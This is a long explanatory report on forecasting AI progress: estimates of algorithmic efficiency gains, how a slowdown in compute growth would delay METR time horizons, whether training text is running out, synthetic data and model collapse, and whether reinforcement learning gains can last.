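If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, better algorithms could make up for some of the loss. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year regardless of compute, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. But if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, effective compute would grow only about 4.7-fold a year. After five years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about ten.

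Many forecasts treat algorithmic progress and growth in computing power as independent. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Whether algorithms would still deliver 3× a year if investment fell depends on what drives their improvement, which the usual way of measuring it doesn't show.

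### Measuring what compute does not explain

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the required compute fell. Few models perform at the same level, so the results are noisy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions one such calculation that implied a gain of 30,000× a year.

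Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead, and most later work starts from their estimate. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an extended scaling law:

error = *a* / (*m* × *N*)^*p* + *b* / (*n* × *D*)^*q*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *D* is the amount of text it trained on. The constants *a*, *b*, *p* and *q* describe how error falls as models and datasets grow. The multipliers *m* and *n* represent improvements in algorithms, and each grows at a constant yearly rate. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so better algorithms have the effect of multiplying it by *m* × *n*.

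The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months on the best fit, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8× a year, or about 22,000× over the whole period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study for its range of 2× to 6×.

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But a developer with better methods may also have more compute, and the fit can't separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this could distort the result badly, and Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining.

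Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the first problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. They used an earlier version of the ECI scale and compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. Their equation is:

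capability = *s* × ln(training compute) + *q*

Here *s* is the gain from more compute and *q* is the quality of the algorithms. The average *s* was 0.168, and *q* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on *s*. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models, which gained less from extra compute, gives 20×. Across all three generations, the estimates range from 1× to 50×.

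On this estimate, algorithms alone would add about 0.3 capability units a year if training compute stopped growing, which is more than half the recent rate of 0.55 from algorithms and compute together. But the calculation assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

Other estimates cover different periods and kinds of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked the cheapest models to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) isolated the progress that all developers shared. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates, giving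 most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derived an estimate from METR's time horizons.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
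| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | not given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level | 16–60× | not given |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see unpublished data, guessed about 4× in 2025. So a severalfold gain each year is plausible, but the ranges are too wide to support any single figure.

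MIRI's estimate is high partly because catching up with existing models is easier than surpassing them. A small model can learn from a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and researchers usually don't count the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no better model to learn from.

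Mertens and colleagues found the same contrast in data on 809 models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold in about two years. But compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. They concluded that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

That share is probably too high. The best early model in the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. As a result, compute appears to have grown almost 5,000-fold between the sample's best early and late models, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have given about 13-fold over the same period.

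### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

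Most components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but testing all the changes together showed a gain of only 7.9×. Adding published estimates for improvements that could not be tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100×.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, and the gap between the designs widened as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Later improvements to the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

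The scaling formula from earlier, error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), shows why this matters. Let *a* and *b* describe the LSTM and *a′* and *b′* the Transformer. If an LSTM needs *G* times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, then:

*a* × (*G* × *C*)^(−*b*) = *a′* × *C*^(−*b′*)

so *G* = constant × *C*^(*b′*/*b* − 1)

In the experiments, *b′* is larger than *b*, so the saving *G* grows whenever compute grows, even if nobody invents anything. If the two were equal, *G* would be the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year while developers' compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would rise by about 27% a year, and if compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop rising too.

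The same series of models shows no yearly progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Its only improvement is mixture of experts, a design that reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of about two. A forecaster who sees rapid gains over an old baseline may therefore be counting the effects of compute growth twice.

By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352 at about 10²² operations, the scale of notable models in 2023. Another 3.7× comes from Chinchilla's finding that developers had been making models too large for their training text. Everything else adds 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have gained only about 20× in a decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have delivered.

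The evidence for such large multipliers is weak, because the experiments were very small. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the two changes still explained most of the total.

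Data is the largest omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer datasets reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, well below the usual estimate of 3×. Small experiments would produce a low figure like this if progress depends on scale, but Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and other sources of improvement, which could help explain it. They suspect that careful filtering of data helps large models less than small ones.

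Recent models also show that capabilities can rise without a larger training run. On the *Rosetta Stone* paper's scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, released about six months later, scores 2.65. A gain of that size normally takes a year, and OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI was spending much more on R&D compute as a whole, and algorithmic progress could depend on that rather than on the size of training runs.

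### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which experiments drive algorithmic progress and experiments need compute. It uses these quantities:

- *Y* is the 50% time horizon.
- *C* is training compute.
- *E* is the compute that developers use for experiments.
- *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, so effective compute is *A* × *C*.
- *R* is total R&D compute, *E* + *C*.
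- *g*(*X*) is the growth rate of any quantity *X*, for example in orders of magnitude a year.

The derivation has five steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*) for some function *F*. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by *ε*%, then *g*(*Y*) = *ε* × [*g*(*A*) + *g*(*C*)].

2. The rate at which algorithms improve depends on experiment compute and on how good algorithms already are: d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. Here *t* is time, *λ* is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives *g*(*A*) ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

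3. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic growth settles at a steady rate. While *E*^*λ* grows faster than *A*^*β*, algorithms speed up until *A*^*β* keeps pace, and the reverse happens if it grows more slowly. Once they grow together, *g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*E*).

4. If developers keep dividing R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as *R*. Substituting into step 1 gives *g*(*Y*) = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*(*R*).

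5. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With *λ* and *β* fixed, *ε* must then have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of R&D compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45, and separate research on OpenAI puts *λ*/*β* at about 0.95. With these values, time horizons should grow about 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.88 times as fast as R&D compute. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where the two grew at nearly the same rate.

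If compute stops growing, the model's projection differs greatly from the *Rosetta Stone* estimate. Algorithms would still improve because developers would still run experiments, but each further gain would be harder to find, and the growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

### What the Llama and Qwen test shows

If *ε* is constant, a chart of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for any set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

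A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, explaining 90.6% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (an R² of 0.906). The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied within the family. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

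The levelling off may also be real. A curve that allows *ε* to fall as compute grows fits better still, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, a compute slowdown means that AI reaches one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

The test supports only the assumption that *ε* is constant. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it can't show what makes algorithms improve, and the crucial second step of the derivation remains an assumption.

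### How long a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Under these plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. Models would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks about seven years later than the trend implies.

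Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. Suppose that horizons double every 7 months until 2028 and every 21 months afterwards. A milestone still two doublings away at that point is delayed by 28 months, and one four doublings away by 56 months. Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than those at 50%, so they need more doublings to reach the same length.

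Time horizons have since grown faster than the forecast assumed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days since 2023. Under the model, this requires R&D compute to have grown faster too, and at OpenAI it apparently did not. OpenAI's projected R&D spending rose 1.8-fold in 2025. If chips improved at their recent rate, that bought roughly 2.7 times as much compute as the year before, compared with a long-run growth rate of a little over threefold a year. This is one year at one company, but it suggests that something besides total R&D compute lengthened time horizons. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate.

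Faster growth also means that models pass more milestones before a later slowdown can delay them. METR published its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the best horizon was about 16 hours then, it needed between three and four more doublings to reach a working month of about 170 hours. It would reach that length around August 2027 at the recent pace, or in early 2028 at the slower long-run pace. Either way, models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability by the time the projected slowdown starts. The slowdown would instead delay progress on longer tasks and higher reliability.

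Spending on compute has not slowed yet, and OpenAI's is still roughly tripling every year. Anthropic's has grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year now, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to R&D compute. The slowdown is projected to begin in 2028, so spending in 2026 can't confirm or refute it.

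Even a marked slowdown in compute growth might only return AI progress to its earlier pace. If growth in R&D compute fell by the same proportion as a drop from fivefold to 2.5-fold, the recent doubling time would lengthen under the model from 131 days to about 230, or seven and a half months. METR first reported a similar doubling time of seven months. Forecasts that extend that original trend would then be slightly too optimistic, and forecasts that extend the recent one would be far too optimistic.

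### The missing researchers

The model leaves out the people who find new algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, *L*, by replacing *E*^*λ* in the second step with (*E*^(1−*α*) × *L*^*α*)^*λ*. The weight on labour, *α*, is about 0.67 in the research on OpenAI they use. They calculate that if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

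The change is small even though labour has twice the weight of experiment compute, because labour affects only the algorithms, while compute also contributes directly through training. Staff numbers have also grown more slowly than compute. Whitfill and colleagues add that hiring would probably slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both. In that case, the original result holds.

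Their reply is somewhat weaker if OpenAI has hired faster than they assumed. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If staff grows at that rate and R&D compute grows about 3.5-fold, the same formula gives a reduction of about 38%.

The appendix covers only human researchers. A company can't triple its human staff every year for long, but it could run many more AI researchers on the same chips as models came to need less computing power. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no self-sustaining acceleration of this kind occurs, and say their model holds only until one begins.

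## Is useful training data running out?

A developer with more training compute can spend it on a larger model, on more training text, or on both. Researchers measure text in tokens, pieces of words that average about 0.8 of an English word. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with *N* parameters and *D* tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a developer gets the best model for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing *N* with *D*/20 gives:

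*D* ≈ √(20/6 × *C*)

Under this rule, a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of GPT-4's, would need about 8 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, the size projected for 2030, would use 10,000 times as much compute and need about 800 trillion tokens, or 100 times as much text.

Developers now often use far more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, using about 10²⁵ operations. The rule recommends just under 6 trillion tokens for that much computation. The comparison is rough, since the rule is meant for models that use all their parameters for every token.

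### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the training data supply, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), covers public text written by people.

1. They took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and multiplied it by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes. A token is about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.
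2. Much web text is too poor to help a model. From experiments with filtering, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, or roughly 100 trillion tokens near the middle of that range.
3. A model can learn from the same text more than once, so they multiplied the total again, by up to five.

The estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It already includes the benefit of repeating text, so repetition isn't an additional way around the limit.

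Villalobos and colleagues combined two methods to project demand. One assumed that training sets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had in the past, from about 10 trillion tokens. The other applied the 20-token rule to expected growth in compute. They estimated an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the median would be 2027.

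The estimate leaves out images, video, private messages, text written by models, and text that companies pay people to write. New public text adds little, because the web probably grows by no more than 10% a year.

A 2022 version of the same study projected that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. In April 2024, Semafor reported that a new Stanford study still warned of text running out within months, while Epoch AI was preparing to push its own date back by years. The first estimate of this limit was much too pessimistic, as were the cost floors in solar models.

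### Training sets in late 2026

Published training set sizes have fallen well behind their old trend. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Epoch AI found that training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would have passed 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is about a third of that, and other developers' training sets are about the size of Llama 3's or smaller. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

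This is weak evidence of a shortage, because these developers also have much less compute than the leading companies. DeepSeek's run was less than a hundredth of the size estimated for the largest models of 2026. Under the 20-token rule, those models would need about 66 trillion tokens, which the public web can supply. At DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters, they would need about 380 trillion, more than the central estimate of the whole stock. The companies most likely to be short of text don't publish how much they use.

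Developers who do publish describe a shortage of high-quality text more than of text overall. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, calls the scarcity of high-quality Korean data a fundamental challenge. For the next version, Upstage collected 20 trillion tokens and kept only 10 trillion, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

### Getting more from existing data

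While demand for data grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the date it runs out by only about nine and a half months. A new source that adds a fixed amount of data therefore delays that date only slightly, even if the amount is large.

Repeating training text works for a few passes. Villalobos and colleagues relied on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that repetition could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. However, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on only 5 billion tokens, and its predictions got worse after three passes. This was a case of extreme scarcity, with less than two tokens per parameter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the value of repetition depends on model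 size and the number of tokens per parameter, so no single multiplier fits every run.

A larger model can learn more from the same text. DeepSeek trained two models on nearly the same amount of data, with 32 trillion tokens for the smaller one, which has 284 billion parameters, and slightly more for the larger. Before any further training, the smaller model scored 30% on a test of factual recall and the larger one scored 55%.

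This gain is limited. In the extended scaling law described earlier, one part of the error falls as the model grows and the other falls as the amount of training text grows. When developers follow the 20-token rule, the two parts are roughly equal, so a larger model alone can remove only about half of the reducible error. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model is worth about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, after which progress levels off.

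Images and video could add a lot of data, but how much they would teach a language model is unclear. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, and thought this too little to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI has since suggested that such data might expand the stock tenfold or more. These figures depend on a convention that counts one second of video as about 30 tokens. An hour of video then counts as much as an 86,000-word novel, though few videos contain that much usable knowledge. However, Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that training on images and text together improved performance on both.

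In a 2024 study of limits on scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the available data, counting images, video and repeated data, would allow a training run of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations by 2030. The low end is below the projected 2 × 10²⁹, so data could be the limit instead of power.

### Buying data

Fortune (2024) reported that by 2024, OpenAI and Google were paying for access to Reddit discussions and news articles. Private text is a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Even if one developer could use all of this text, it would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. Any developer is unlikely to do so, because rival companies hold the data, and using people's messages would violate their privacy and risk lawsuits.

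Companies also can't pay people to write enough text for pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Paid experts are more useful for data that is valuable in small amounts. Epoch AI expects the most valuable kinds to include hard problems with answers that a program can check, and material on subjects that the web covers poorly. In RL, a model can also generate a lot of training data from a few such problems. For DeepSeek's R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data led to trillions of generated ones.

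### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which models generate, is the one source that can grow along with compute. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The value of such text for training depends on whether models learn anything from it that they did not learn from the original human text.

Developers now use synthetic data on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of models pretrained on a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The institute generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's 19.7 trillion tokens, and synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the mixture late in training.

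Roberts and colleagues tested this more directly by having a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. In one experiment, the model doing the rewriting was the same size as the one being trained and had learned only from the same 5 billion tokens, so the rewrites could not add outside knowledge. Adding them still beat the best result from the original text alone at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. Rewriting seems to help a model learn more from the same text. It is unknown whether this still works for a model hundreds of times larger, trained on trillions of tokens.

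In their other experiment, an outside model did the rewriting. The newly trained model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, though it was slightly worse on average. For mathematics and code, the best mixture eventually contained only rewrites. However, the rewriter had learned from better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so some of the gain came from the rewriter's knowledge, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to use this way.

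### When model output degrades a model

Training on model output can also make models worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who found that when each new model learns from the output of the last, the models' text becomes more uniform and less realistic, an effect called model collapse.

When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model reproduces it at exactly that rate. A sample of 10,000 documents generated by that model has a 37% chance of omitting the fact. A model trained only on a sample that omits the fact can't learn it, and each further generation of models loses more rare material.

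Degradation is much less of a danger under some conditions:

- Developers keep human text in the mixture, so rare material can return.
- The generated text is varied. Rewriting many different documents helps here, because each rewrite starts from something a person wrote.
- Something outside the model checks the output. A program can test code or a proof and discard the failures, but it can't do the same for an essay on history.

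Developers therefore treat synthetic data they generate on purpose differently from model-written text they collect by accident. DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to limit model-written text in their human data. If others have to do the same, the web's recent growth will add less useful training data than its size suggests.

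### Was data behind the past surprises?

The abundance of text was mostly a precondition for fast progress and doesn't by itself explain why forecasts were too low. In the years when they missed by a lot, developers had more compute and used more of the text already on the web, but the web itself didn't suddenly grow. Without that text, the extra compute would have achieved less.

Better data selection did contribute, as with Minerva's technical writing and the newer datasets that Patel and Han tested. Most estimates already include such gains in algorithmic efficiency, so a forecaster who adds "better data" as a separate driver would count them twice.

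The other was an underestimate of how much text was available. One team in the 2022 tournament expected scarce text to keep models small. At the time, the leading estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, a small fraction of today's estimate. Forecasters who now treat 2028 as a firm date for the end of pretraining gains could repeat that mistake.

### How a shortage would show up

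Developers would probably be the first to notice a data shortage. Roberts and colleagues used small training runs to predict the error of a run 33 times larger to within 1.1%. If a company's large runs fell increasingly short of such predictions while it made more passes over the same text, a lack of new data would be a likely cause.

Outsiders would find a data shortage harder to identify, because it would look like slower algorithmic progress in their estimates. Published models show no clear sign of such a slowdown yet. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier, and attributes part of the gain to better data.

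A shortage would also affect some abilities more than others. Progress could slow in factual knowledge and in languages with little text, but continue in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate problems and check the answers. K2-Horizon's largest model fits this pattern. Before its final stage of training, it led four comparable models on two mathematics tests but trailed slightly on general knowledge. The models differ in many other ways, so synthetic data may not be the reason. METR's time horizons are based largely on software tasks, so they might keep lengthening during a shortage that would show up in a test of factual recall.

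Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that compute was still the largest cost of developing a frontier model, at about half the total, followed by staff.

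## Is reinforcement learning a lasting source of gains or a one-off jump?

A shortage of human text constrains RL much less than pretraining, and RL is also the leading explanation for AI's faster progress since 2024. But developers could expand RL so quickly partly because they started with so little of it, and they can't repeat that growth from a small base.

### How checkable tasks produced reasoning models

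In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 solutions to each maths problem. They scored each solution 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then compared its score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely, with a stronger push the further they are from the average. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

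Checking a result or trying a second approach often leads to a right answer, so reinforcement learning encourages both, and solutions get longer. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. The May 2025 version used about 23,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* adds that models able to reason coherently for longer can also plan and use tools such as web search, which made them useful as agents.

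The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, attributes most of the initial gain from RL to longer reasoning. RL made the first reasoning models noticeably better even with the amount of reasoning held fixed, but teaching them to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens helped much more. The total cost of training rose by only about 1%, while the cost of an answer at full performance rose about 30-fold.

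### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the 17 record scores set on the ECI from December 2021 to December 2025. Two connected straight lines fitted the scores better than a single line, with the best-fitting break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI found a similar break in METR's time horizons, with growth speeding up by 40% in October 2024.

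The ECI break appears to come too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Its 90% range ends in August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September. Part of this mismatch comes from the method, which requires the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would pull the estimated break to an earlier date. But some of the improvement did come before September. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored almost six points higher in May 2024 than the best model of that February, although both scores are uncertain.

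A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data and measured how well it predicted the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. This method is a better guide for forecasters than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

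Progress had clearly sped up on three of the study's four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of maths benchmarks. Across these three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

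The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on maths and programming, which suit RL, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

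### Could the benchmarks have created the break?

For its maths index, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability with this formula:

probability of a right answer = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is again a curve that rises from zero to one. The ECI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks.

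The objection is that researchers changed what they were measuring at about the time developers changed their models. Many newer benchmarks test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Suppose a new model gains 20 points in these skills and 5 points in everything else. An index that weights the two equally will rise by 12.5 points. If new benchmarks raise the weight on these skills to 80%, the index will rise by 17 points for the same model.

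METR's measure could have a related problem, because its short and long tasks come from separate collections. If the long tasks distinguish between models more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up once models reach them. The ECI and METR's time horizon could therefore share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. The flat result on WeirdML V2 fits this objection as well as Epoch AI's explanation.

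The objection casts doubt on the size of the break, but reasoning models do also beat earlier models on the same tests. OpenAI provides something close to a natural experiment. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, the gains came from what OpenAI did after pretraining:

| Model | Release | ECI score |
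|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 128.9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

That is a gain of 21 points in a year from one pretrained model. The steps also got smaller. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the score rose by 4.5 points. Ord infers from later results that GPT-5 may have used ten times as much again, and that step added 3.2 points. The difference between the two steps is within the margin of error, but diminishing returns would not be surprising when the underlying model stays the same.

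### The catch-up can happen only once

Suppose that a developer has a fixed training budget of 100 units of compute and spends 1 unit on RL. It then moves half the budget to RL, and a year later the whole budget quadruples:

| | At the start | After the shift | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Pretraining | 99 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Growth in RL compute | – | 50× | 4× |

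The shift multiplies RL compute by 50 without raising total spending. Pretraining compute falls by about half, which the growing budget makes up in six months. But the developer cannot repeat the shift, because even giving up pretraining altogether would only double RL compute. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

RL started small. Khatri and colleagues put RL compute for R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated about 20% for R1. Growth was also very fast, since o3 came only four months after o1. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. At that rate, if the total compute budget quadruples each year, RL's share would rise from 1% to 50% in about eight and a half months.

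Epoch AI therefore forecast in 2025 that RL compute would probably catch up with total training compute by 2026. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

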